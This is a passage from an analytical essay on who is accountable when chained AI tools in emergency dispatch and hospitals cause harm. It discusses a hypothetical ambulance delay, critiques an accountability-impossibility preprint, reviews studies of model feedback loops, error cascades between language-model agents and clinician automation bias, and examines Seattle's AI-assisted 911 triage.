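Santoro's main example is a hypothetical city that buys one platform to run its traffic, energy, policing and budget. Somebody designed that platform as a whole, whereas five tools bought separately each have their own designers and may have no overall designer. The person with the most discretion could be an IT contractor who was asked to connect the scoring tool to the dispatch screen. The contractor might give the call handler 20 seconds to change a score because that seems reasonable, without realizing that this is a medical decision.

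In *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, Salvini, Reinmund and colleagues examined three fields in which decisions come to be made in a different place: aviation, adult social care and driver monitoring. In each field, many people may share authority before the automated system arrives. The system can disrupt these arrangements or leave some people with less power, and organisations may not have evaluated that possibility. The researchers also warn that users without technical training may take a system beyond its intended limits, which makes it hard to send every complaint to the designer. In the sepsis example, the hospital made the important choice when it connected the alert to its antibiotic orders.

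Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that organisations normally assign responsibility at identifiable decision points, but an AI agent can combine several of these into one continuous sequence. By the time a person sees the result, it may be too late to intervene. Even a complete list of who was in charge of each step would then be of limited use, because nobody had a chance to act between the steps.

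### Blaming the nearest person

When it is unclear who had control, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

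The dispatcher is an obvious person to hold responsible because her login is on the order. A manager who looks only at the log will see that she let the order through, but not how little time or information she had.

The opposite mistake is to blame nobody because the system acted "autonomously". An article on AIhub argues that this explanation distracts from human decisions about how to train the system, what to let it do and where to use it.

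Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, give a practical reason to avoid both mistakes. Control enables people to get good results and accountability motivates them to, so the same people need to have both. Here, the dispatcher is accountable for a decision mostly controlled by whoever set the timer, who has little accountability for it. Disciplining the dispatcher might make her more careful, but she still couldn't complete a 40-second check in 15 seconds.

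### A claimed proof that nobody can answer

An April 2026 preprint proposed what it called the "accountability incompleteness theorem". According to the theorem, once software in certain systems becomes autonomous enough, no way of assigning responsibility can satisfy four basic conditions. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, and its argument deserves a close look because the conclusion would be very important if correct.

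The model consists of people and programs, with arrows showing which influence which. The theorem applies only if the arrows form a loop that includes both a person and a program. For example, a diagnostic program might send its results to a treatment program, which advises a doctor, whose notes go back to the diagnostic program.

Each program gets two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the extent to which its actions come from its own policy instead of following what humans want. Epistemic autonomy is the extent to which an observer can't predict its internal state. Multiplying them gives the program's compound autonomy, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy of any program in such a loop. The conditions on responsibility are as follows:

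- Attributability: only those who helped to cause an outcome can bear responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share of the responsibility can be greater than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one person or program has more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The proof is short. In the model, nobody in the loop can predict certain outcomes with a probability higher than 1 − Λ. Foreseeability therefore limits each member's share to 1 − Λ, and a loop with *n* members can carry at most *n*(1 − Λ) in total. The model also assumes that only members of the loop can affect these outcomes, so attributability prevents anyone outside from taking the rest. Completeness therefore fails if *n*(1 − Λ) is less than 1, which is the case whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, or about 0.67 for a loop of three.

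One worked example, with scores made up for illustration, is a hospital with five doctors and three programs. The diagnostic program has a compound autonomy of 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255, and the treatment program has 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The resource-allocation program is in a loop only with the treatment program, so it doesn't count. Λ is therefore 0.175, far below 0.67. The three members of the smallest loop can together carry up to 3 × 0.825 = 2.475, and completeness requires only 1. So even if the theorem is correct, it doesn't show that responsibility is impossible in this hospital.

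The theorem applies even less to the father's case. His call goes from the phone to the transcript, the score, the vehicle and the hospital, and no result comes back. The preprint treats one-way systems like this as governable however autonomous the tools are. But the daughter still can't find out who decided, so the theorem addresses a different problem from the problem of many hands.

The most doubtful assumption is the foreseeability condition. Suppose a driver runs a red light with a 5 per cent chance of hitting someone, and he hits a pedestrian who was crossing properly. The condition limits the driver's share of responsibility to 0.05. The pedestrian had even less reason to expect the accident, so their shares add up to far less than 1. By this standard, nobody can fully answer for an ordinary road accident that involves no software. The condition wrongly treats the probability of a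 harm as a limit on how much blame someone can deserve for it. People who take a small risk without good reason can deserve all the blame if it causes harm.

The same example undermines the preprint's claim that responsibility is always possible below the threshold. That claim depends on the assumption that the probabilities for the members of the loop add up to at least 1, which they often won't.

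Completeness is doubtful too. The preprint defends it by citing joint and several liability, a legal rule under which an injured person can recover the whole sum from any one of several defendants. But that rule makes each defendant fully liable, whereas completeness requires them to divide a fixed total. Completeness also allows programs to be assigned shares. Two of the three members of the hospital's loop are programs, so an allocation could satisfy all four conditions and still give most of the responsibility to software, which would not help a patient.

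The preprint argues that people outside the loop can't affect the outcome because their actions don't change the equations that describe the loop. However, a nurse who types in the wrong pulse can change what the diagnostic program recommends without changing any equation. More importantly, the managers who bought and connected the programs helped determine the equations. Leaving these people out makes it much easier to conclude that nobody is responsible.

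The preprint tests its theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, using the theorem's own formula to calculate the results. It reports a perfect match but acknowledges that the test only checks internal consistency. The claim that transparency can't help unless it reduces autonomy has a similar problem. By definition, a program counts as less autonomous when people can predict it better, even if it does exactly the same work as before.

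The remaining result is narrow. If each individual's share of responsibility is limited by what that individual could foresee, the shares may not add up to 1. According to the preprint, this impossibility disappears if a group can bear responsibility collectively. The result is a reason to doubt this way of dividing responsibility, but it leaves open whether people can answer for connected systems in some other way.

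### Replies to the idea of a gap

Some philosophers doubt that a responsibility gap exists. Daniel Tigard, who rejected the idea in 2021, emphasises that responsibility covers several practices, including attributing an act to someone, asking for their reasons and holding them to account. If one of these fails, the others may still work. Peter Königs argued in 2022 that people who worry about responsibility gaps need to explain more clearly when the gaps occur and why they would be bad.

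Königs's challenge seems fair, but hospitals and ambulance services have a reasonable answer to its second half. If nobody is responsible for how the tools work together, the next man who complains of indigestion may also wait 24 minutes. That is a good reason to make somebody responsible for fixing the problem, even without deciding who was to blame for it.

A simpler reply is that the deployer, the organisation that uses the tools, is responsible whatever they do. The ambulance service chose its tools, connected them and benefits from them. It can also test them together by planting a fictitious call, which a supplier of one tool usually can't do. Thompson would accept part of this, since he thinks courts can fine organisations and make them pay compensation without deciding whether they are moral agents. He objects only if people then stop looking for the individuals responsible.

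This reply gets harder to apply when a case passes between organisations. The ambulance service told the hospital to expect a man with indigestion, and the hospital booked him an ordinary cubicle. Each can argue that its own part was reasonable. A small ambulance service may also lack the money or the contractual right to examine the software it has to answer for. I think the deployer is still the best place to start, because otherwise the patient has to find the right supplier.

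In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) argue for joint accountability. Because the parties involved in a decision made with AI depend on one another, they should answer for it together and share information instead of looking for a scapegoat. Explaining a model's output can help the parties do this, but the researchers don't consider it a complete solution. They also cite the argument that clinicians can't be completely accountable for a decision made with AI if they neither control the decision nor know its likely consequences.

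Joint accountability would help explain the delay in the father's case. The call handler knows how he sounded, the supplier knows how the score works, and the service knows why it reserved the ambulance, so they would have to talk to each other to explain what happened. But Thompson warns that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything, so each repair would still need one person assigned to carry it out.

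### What a harmed person may want

Much of this disagreement arises because people use "responsibility" to mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing on who must pay leaves out other useful parts of responsibility, such as having to answer for what happened. The daughter might want an explanation, a correction, compensation or someone to blame, and at least some of these are still possible when many hands contributed to the decision.

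Somebody could explain the decision if they had the recording of the call, the transcript, the score, the list of free ambulances (including the one the dispatcher couldn't see) and the time of each step. Several organisations hold these records, which makes an explanation slower but not impossible. Missing records and secrecy are bigger obstacles. Bagave and colleagues mention non-disclosure agreements and trade secrets as limits on transparency. They also describe robot data recorders that work rather like an aircraft's flight recorder.

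Someone can easily correct the father's record, which says indigestion, but changing the system to protect the next patient is much harder. Each supplier can show that its own tool worked, and nobody has authority over the connections between the tools. This problem of many hands is a serious obstacle, but a service can remove it by giving someone that authority.

Correcting a failure also depends on an explanation that identifies the people involved. Thompson criticises the commission on the terrorist attacks of September 2001 for reporting that information "was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it. Readers couldn't tell which jobs to redesign to prevent another failure. A report on the father's case would have the same flaw if it blamed "poor integration" without mentioning who had set the timers.

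Compensation requires somebody to pay and, usually, evidence that the delay made the injury worse, but it doesn't require anyone to have behaved badly. A claim can be held up if the ambulance service, the hospital and the suppliers all blame each other. A rule could avoid this by making one of them pay first and recover money from the others later. Showing that an ambulance 16 minutes earlier would have saved more of the father's heart muscle may be harder, but it would be just as hard if one person had made every decision.

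Involving many people in a decision can prevent blame in particular. To blame someone for the whole injury, the daughter would need to find a person who knew, or should have known, what was likely to happen and who could have stopped it. There may be no such person. She might fairly blame a manager for failing to test the tools together, but that is a much smaller fault than knowingly leaving a man with a heart attack to wait. If she insists on a name, the service will probably name the dispatcher first, because the dispatcher's name is on the order.

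## Simulations of interacting models and trials of human review

The father's case is invented, so it can't show whether real models interfere with each other or whether real clinicians follow software's recommendations. Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately, using simulations of connected models for the first and trials of how people respond to a tool's advice for the second.

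### When a successful warning spoils the record

Suppose 100 patients in intensive care have the same dangerous combination of readings, and 40 of them would normally die. The hospital introduces a model that recognises the combination, doctors treat these patients sooner, and only 30 die. The records now show 70 survivors, but not that 10 of them survived because of the warning. If engineers retrain the model on these records, it will underestimate how dangerous the readings are without early treatment.

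Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call this a "label inversion", because the label, the recorded outcome from which a model learns, is the opposite of what would have happened without the warning. The researchers simulated the effect with the records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in two US hospital systems, in New York and Boston. They changed some of the recorded outcomes as if doctors had acted on a certain share of the correct warnings and saved the patients. They set each model's threshold to catch 90 per cent of the patients who would have the bad outcome, so most of the decline in performance appears as extra false alarms.

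The first simulation was of a hospital that repeatedly retrains a model for predicting death. Even if only 5 per cent of correct warnings saved someone, one round of retraining cut the model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly does not flag) from 0.44 to 0.27, raising false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Averaged over all the rounds, specificity fell further when warnings saved more patients, from 0.60 to 0.48 if 5 per cent of them succeeded and to 0.41 if half did.

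These figures are hard to interpret because the simulation also assumes that 1 per cent of the patients whom the model correctly marks as safe get less attention as a result and die. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die and specificity is 0.44, a 5 per cent success rate saves four or five people, while neglect kills about four of the 396 correctly marked as safe. These extra deaths are among patients who looked well, so the retrained model has to flag many more people to keep catching 90 per cent of those who die. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining harms the model even with little or no neglect, but the losses above include the effect of neglect.

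In another scenario, engineers build a new model while an older one is in use, and they may not know that the older one exists. The older model warns of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal. The new one predicts death and is trained on records made while doctors were acting on the kidney warnings. Those records contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to kidney injury. If half of the correct kidney warnings succeeded, 185 of the deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model had a specificity of 0.54 instead of 0.63. If 5 per cent succeeded, 18 deaths disappeared and specificity was 0.58.

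The last scenario has both models in use at once. They make their predictions from the same readings, and a doctor who acts on one prediction changes the patient's condition, so the other prediction may no longer apply. When doctors acted on 10 per cent of correct warnings, this invalidated 118 kidney predictions and 141 death predictions out of 23,053. At 75 per cent, it invalidated 5,841 and 6,962. The share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. (Both start below half because a threshold that catches 90 per cent of cases also produces so many false alarms.)

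This result depends heavily on how the researchers defined an invalid prediction. In the simulation, any action on one warning makes the other prediction invalid, whereas a real treatment for the kidneys might hardly change a patient's risk of death. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that the size of such changes is hard to measure. They still recommend that hospitals recalculate every prediction after each change in treatment, and they say that producing all predictions in a batch every few hours could be harmful.

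The simulation is several years old, and its models used only tables of measurements. Newer tools also use notes and images, but Vaid and colleagues argue that these tools will have the same problem because they learn from the same recorded outcomes.

### Repairs and false signs of failure

Vaid and colleagues tried retraining a model without the affected patients, and also tried adding data on which patients had already had a prediction acted on. Neither method fully restored performance. Leaving patients out removes many of the sickest people, whose cases are the most important for training. Both methods also require a record of which predictions the staff acted on. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking the people whom predictions affect.

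*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that recording these interventions directly is often impractical, particularly in the UK, where most healthcare settings lack the digital infrastructure. The alternative is a hold-out set, a group of patients whom doctors treat without seeing the model's scores. Their records show what happens under ordinary care, so engineers can safely learn from them. But these patients go without a tool that the hospital believes is helping everyone else.

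Later work shows that the same feedback can mislead anyone who monitors a model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated doctors treating more of the patients flagged by a published hospital model. As the treatments became more common and more effective, the model's measured performance fell sharply, although its real ability to predict hadn't changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's blood pressure will drop dangerously within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure holds, and the model appears to have exaggerated the risk. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might switch it off, even though its warnings were leading to effective treatment.

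The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that stay accurate after deployment and still cause harm. For example, if a model predicts that a certain group of patients will do badly even with treatment, doctors may give their beds to others. The group then does badly, which makes the model look accurate.

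Retraining doesn't always make a model worse. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts at emergency triage whether a patient will need a hospital bed. The model's training data came from 2016 and 2017, and the simulation covered 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, the model was right in 83.0 per cent of cases, and retraining every six months raised this to 85.9 per cent. Retraining probably did no harm here because a patient who needs a bed still needs one after the model predicts it, whereas doctors who receive a warning try to prevent the predicted outcome. Before retraining a model, a hospital should therefore ask whether acting on a prediction changes the outcome that the model will learn from.

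### Errors that travel between language models

More recent research looks at language-model agents, programs that each do part of a task and pass text to the next. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers language models that evaluate other models' output, gives a simple estimate of how errors build up across stages. If each of five stages has a 10 per cent chance of making an error, and no stage corrects another, the chance that at least one error reaches the end is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If the chance at each stage is 15 per cent, the result is about 56 per cent. The review presents these as preliminary design figures that need testing on real systems.

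Later stages can sometimes correct an error, but this seems to get harder further along the chain. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) models a chain of four agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer), each of which receives only the previous agent's text. The probability that an error escapes later checks rises from 24.6 per cent at the first boundary to 89.3 per cent at the last. In one example, the researcher gives a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. Anyone with the accounts could spot the mistake, but a reviewer who receives only a paragraph about falling profits may have no figure to check. The study doesn't focus on medicine, but it lists medical summaries among the uses with the same weakness.

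Choosing the best model for each task doesn't guarantee the best system either. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) assembled a diagnostic system from the models that did best at each separate task. The system followed guidelines efficiently and kept costs down, but only 67.7 per cent of its diagnoses were correct. Systems in which at least two of the three parts used the same model did better. The study's explanation is that the information collected didn't match what the diagnosing agent needed. The agents also couldn't converse, so the diagnosing agent couldn't request a missing test, as a human doctor would have. Letting the agents ask questions might fix much of the problem.

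An early mistake can also come from a person. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) warns that a cue given early in a conversation can spread through several agents and increasingly influence their joint conclusion. In *Toward Vibe Medicine* (2026), developers tested whether a later agent in their system could stop such a mistake. They planted an error early in each case, then compared a general language model, two specialised agents each working alone, and the same two working in sequence. They conclude that their system supports reliable decisions. This is the right kind of test for a connected system, but a language model wrote the cases and the developers were testing their own product.

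### Dispatchers who didn't follow the alerts

In a real service, a person usually sees the result before anything happens to the patient. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested how dispatchers in Copenhagen's emergency call centre responded to results from software made by Corti, whose product Seattle also uses. The software is a short chain in which one model reads another's transcript, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that it doesn't explain its conclusions to the dispatcher.

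The trial ran for 16 months. Whenever the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly selected whether the dispatcher would see an alert. In the control group, the software recorded when it would have raised the alert but displayed nothing. The researchers then used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to identify the patients who had actually had an arrest. After further exclusions, such as repeat calls and calls where someone had already started resuscitation, they compared 654 calls.

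| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for resuscitation | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert when they could see it and 22 seconds after when it was hidden, so displaying it seems to have changed very little.

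The alerts may still have been useful. The researchers planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests, so an improvement that large was impossible. Only calls that the software flagged could enter the trial, and these were probably the easier ones. Across all the calls the software processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent of arrests and the software 85.0 per cent. By a rough calculation from the table, the trial's results are compatible with anything from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about seven.

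It is clearer in the trial that the dispatcher made the decision. In 22 calls, the dispatcher saw a correct alert and still didn't recognise the arrest. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it may have deprived some patients of their best chance of survival. But more than four in five alerts were false, so dispatchers had good reason to doubt any particular one. The alert also had no timer, so if the dispatcher ignored it, the call went on as before.

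Blomberg and colleagues also calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent. This is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. A manager could get much the same result by connecting the alert directly to the dispatch software. The extra ambulances might be justified, given how quickly a cardiac arrest kills, but the alert software would then be making the decision. People would also have to take over whenever it was down. During the trial, downtime kept it from processing a quarter of the calls.

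### Clinicians given wrong advice

Copenhagen's dispatchers sometimes ignored good advice. To find out whether clinicians accept bad advice, researchers plant errors in a tool's recommendations.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

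Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the quality of the physician's reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent with correct advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the group with correct advice and 76.1 per cent in the other.

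These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation hurts performance. Half of the cases in the flawed set had correct advice, so if physicians did equally well on those, they lost about 28 points on the rest. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so its wrong advice could not have misled the others.

The course didn't make the physicians immune to flawed AI advice, but all of them took the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, which leaves open whether flawed advice is worse than none.

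Warnings may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light.

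To set the traffic light, the researchers averaged ratings from three other language models. The light was meant to keep physicians from trusting one model too much, but if all four models make the same mistake, the physician will see a green light beside wrong advice.

Reviewers can also do damage by rejecting good advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment mostly with nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. At those rates, reviewers of the tool in the earlier example, which makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, would stop 25 errors and reject about 158 correct proposals. If every rejection of a correct proposal led to a wrong result, there would be 183 wrong results, compared with 50 without review. Real reviewers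 would probably reject fewer proposals once they learned that the tool was usually right, but they might then miss more errors.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong that often, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to an error than of how many errors they would miss in practice.

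Explanations have helped less than one might hope. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which predictions from a systematically biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent. With explanations attached, accuracy was 63.9 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

All of these experiments used prepared cases, whereas *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. To check whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tried to tell which notes came from doctors who had its help. They did barely better than guessing, and they found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between the two groups. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught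 a serious error. The notes would also look the same if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

### Stroke alerts that saved time

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Specialists can often remove the clot through a thin tube, usually inserted at the groin, in a procedure called thrombectomy. It works better the sooner it starts, but first someone has to notice the blockage on a scan and bring together several teams.

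Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, studied software that connects these steps. The scanner sends its images to a Viz.ai program that looks for a blocked artery. Within about five minutes, the program alerts the whole stroke team on their phones, and they can view the images and message one another in the same app. Four hospitals in the Houston area switched the alerts on at different times. The order was random, except that the researchers put the academic hospital last.

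The trial included 243 patients. With the alerts on, the typical time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes, from about 100. Most of the reduction came between the scan and the procedure, perhaps because everyone could start preparing at once instead of waiting for a call from the previous person. The researchers also suggest that staff may have worked faster because they knew colleagues could see the messages.

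The benefit to patients is less certain. After 90 days, 42 per cent of patients treated with the alerts on could live independently, compared with 32 per cent before, but chance could easily explain the difference. Deaths fell from 31 to 13 per cent, a very large drop for a saving of 11 minutes, and the researchers have no clear explanation. They mention that fewer patients in the later group had a blockage in the internal carotid artery, which other studies link to a higher risk of death.

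The stroke alert notifies more people about a patient, but doctors still look at the scan and decide whether to operate. If the program misses a clot, the radiologist can still find it, provided that nobody has started to assume that no alert means no clot. The trial can't show whether people make that assumption, because it included only patients who had the procedure, and a patient whose clot everyone missed would not have had it.

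Similar software may also help when a patient has to move between hospitals. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* summarises a study of 262 patients in which transfers to a specialist centre became 37 minutes faster after the hospitals introduced Viz.ai. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, found faster treatment among 222 patients at one centre. Both studies compared patients before and after the change, and one of Akhter's co-authors works for Viz.ai. Hospitals constantly try to shorten these times, so some or all of the improvement may have come from something other than the software. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues staggered the start across hospitals to address this problem.

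Alerts have apparently helped on ordinary wards too. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a warning system that combines nurses' expertise with AI. In a study led by a Columbia researcher, CONCERN shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis by 7.5 per cent. Patients were also about 25 per cent more likely to move to intensive care, so a hospital with no free intensive care beds might not get the same results.

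### One tool and one reviewer

Most of these trials test one product and the people who use it, usually inside one organisation. The Copenhagen researchers measured whether dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest, not whether the alerts changed care in the ambulance or hospital. The physicians in Pakistan wrote down diagnoses that nobody acted on. In a connected system, the next tool might have acted on them.

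Multiplying results from single reviewers can make a chain look safer than it is. Suppose three people in a row each stop half of the errors they see. If each of them examined the whole case independently, one error in eight would get through. But if, as in the father's case, the first person hears the call and the others see only the number 3, the later two have nothing to examine, so half of the errors get through. If the first person also becomes less careful because two others will look at the case later, the result could be worse than with one reviewer. None of the trials above measured these effects.

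Randomised trials also typically take a year or more, by which time the model being tested may be out of date, according to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*. Medical definitions change too. When experts redefined sepsis in 2016, they changed what counts as a correct answer for models that predict it. A chain of tools from five suppliers is even harder to test, because any supplier might release an update during the trial.

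In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) offer a procedure for testing AI together with its users, which they tried with nurses who had to recognise patient emergencies. A similar procedure might work for a whole chain of connected systems. Several ambulance services that already own the same tools could switch on the connections between those tools in random order, as the Houston hospitals did with their alerts. Researchers could then phone in fictitious cases, including a man with a heart attack who insists that it is indigestion, and measure how long the software takes to propose the right ambulance and alert the heart team. The hospitals would also have to take part, because a test that ended at the ambulance would not show whether the man had been assigned an ordinary cubicle.

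## Emergency call centres: Seattle and New Orleans

Since late 2023, AI software has been used on live calls to 911, the US emergency number, in Seattle and New Orleans. In Seattle, a program listens to every medical call and sometimes suggests that the dispatcher transfer the caller to a nurse instead of sending an ambulance straight away. A person decides on every transfer, but the city has stopped measuring how long transferred callers wait. In New Orleans, a program speaks to some callers itself, but only if they seem to be reporting a car crash that the call centre already knows about. This sounds more alarming than Seattle's tool, and a newspaper wrongly described it as a replacement for human operators.

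### From a message on a screen to an untimed ambulance

Seattle's program comes from Corti, the company whose software the Copenhagen trial tested. According to The Seattle Times, the fire department and Corti signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019. *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026), published in The Next Web, dates the partnership to 2021. At first the department used the AI only to check completed calls, because its staff could review just a small share of them. The live prompts began in December 2023.

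The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told the city council that the software responds to the caller's words, pace and tone. When the software identifies a call as suitable for the nurse line, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen. If the dispatcher agrees, the call goes to a nurse in Texas who works for American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. The nurse can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send an Uber to take the caller to a clinic, or order an ambulance.

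The last option changes the caller's position most. AMR used to face penalties if its ambulances did not arrive promptly. *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman, 2026) reports that when the fire department opened the nurse line in 2022, it changed the contract to exempt ambulances ordered by nurses from the time standards and the tracking. Whether a time standard applies to a caller's ambulance therefore depends on whether the dispatcher sends it or a nurse orders it.

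The Seattle Fire Department had a good reason to open the nurse line. If a nurse can help someone with a minor problem, an ambulance stays free for someone having a heart attack. The department's *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire, medical and rescue responses* (2026) reports that it sent units to 108,763 incidents in 2025, about 300 a day.

The department says that dispatchers make the decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. This seems right for the transfer. No published account of the prompts mentions a timer, so a dispatcher who ignores a prompt carries on with the call. That is a much better position than that of the dispatcher in the father's case, who had 15 seconds before the order went out. Emily Brice, who helps to run a health law organisation, told The Seattle Times that incentives to agree with the AI could erode dispatchers' control over the decision.

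But the dispatcher controls only the transfer. If the nurse orders an ambulance, the dispatcher doesn't decide how long the patient waits for it, and no city standard limits the wait. Scoggins told the council that these callers "are now out of our system". KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) quotes councilmember Rob Saka, who wanted humans in the loop "end to end", at the same hearing. Seattle does have people at each stage, but the dispatcher knows the caller, the nurse orders the ambulance, and the city has no record of when it arrives.

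A false alert in Copenhagen could lead a dispatcher to send an unnecessary ambulance, but accepting a mistaken prompt in Seattle could delay help for someone who needs one. The department uses live prompts only for the nurse line, and nothing in its account suggests that the software warns a dispatcher who is about to transfer a seriously ill caller.

### A death before the prompts

In 2022, Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 and ended up on the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, despite calling 911 back several times. According to her estate's lawsuit against the city and AMR, she died without receiving care. AMR settled the case in the summer of 2026.

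The live prompts didn't exist yet, so they can't have contributed to her death. Some summaries get this wrong, including OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry labelled as AI-generated. It says that the use of Corti contributed to delayed responses and at least one wrongful death lawsuit. The mistake may have arisen because one Seattle Times article described both the lawsuit and the prompts.

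Hogan's case is evidence only about the nurse line. Her wait was acceptable under AMR's contract, so it could happen without anyone breaking a rule. Her repeated calls didn't rescue her. A second call handler might reassess a case, but may reasonably assume that help is on the way if the record shows that another organisation is already handling it. The published accounts don't explain what the people who answered her later calls knew.

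A ten-hour wait may have been extremely unusual. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, pointed out that the city can't tell, because it no longer tracks such waits.

Another Seattle death shows how a simple database can have the effects people fear from AI. In November 2021, William Yurek had a heart attack at home and his 13-year-old son called 911. Medics waited for a police escort, allegedly because the call centre had flagged the address as dangerous. In *Former Seattle 911 manager says he warned city about deadly dispatch problem*, Beekman (2022) reports that a former manager at the centre says he had already raised concerns that such flags might be based on wrong information about residents. The practice was still in use more than a year later. Like the rule that reserved an ambulance in the father's case, the flag affected the response before anyone had heard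 what was wrong with the patient.

### What the rise in transfers can show

In a 2024 news release from Corti, the fire department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the company's technology with a 50 per cent increase in calls sent to the nurse line. A department spokesperson told The Seattle Times in May 2026 that the increase was actually 32 per cent.

Even the corrected figure doesn't show that the prompts caused the rise. The nurse line was less than two years old when the prompts began, and dispatchers might have used it more anyway as they got to know it. Unlike the randomised Copenhagen trial, a comparison of Seattle's totals before and after December 2023 can't rule out such explanations.

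Corti says that the increase was in line with the department's protocols. If so, dispatchers had been sending ambulances to people they could have transferred under the rules, and the prompts may have corrected a wasteful habit. But a transfer can follow the protocol and still turn out badly. The total of 320 extra callers would be the same whether ten or 70 of them were seriously ill and the rest needed only advice.

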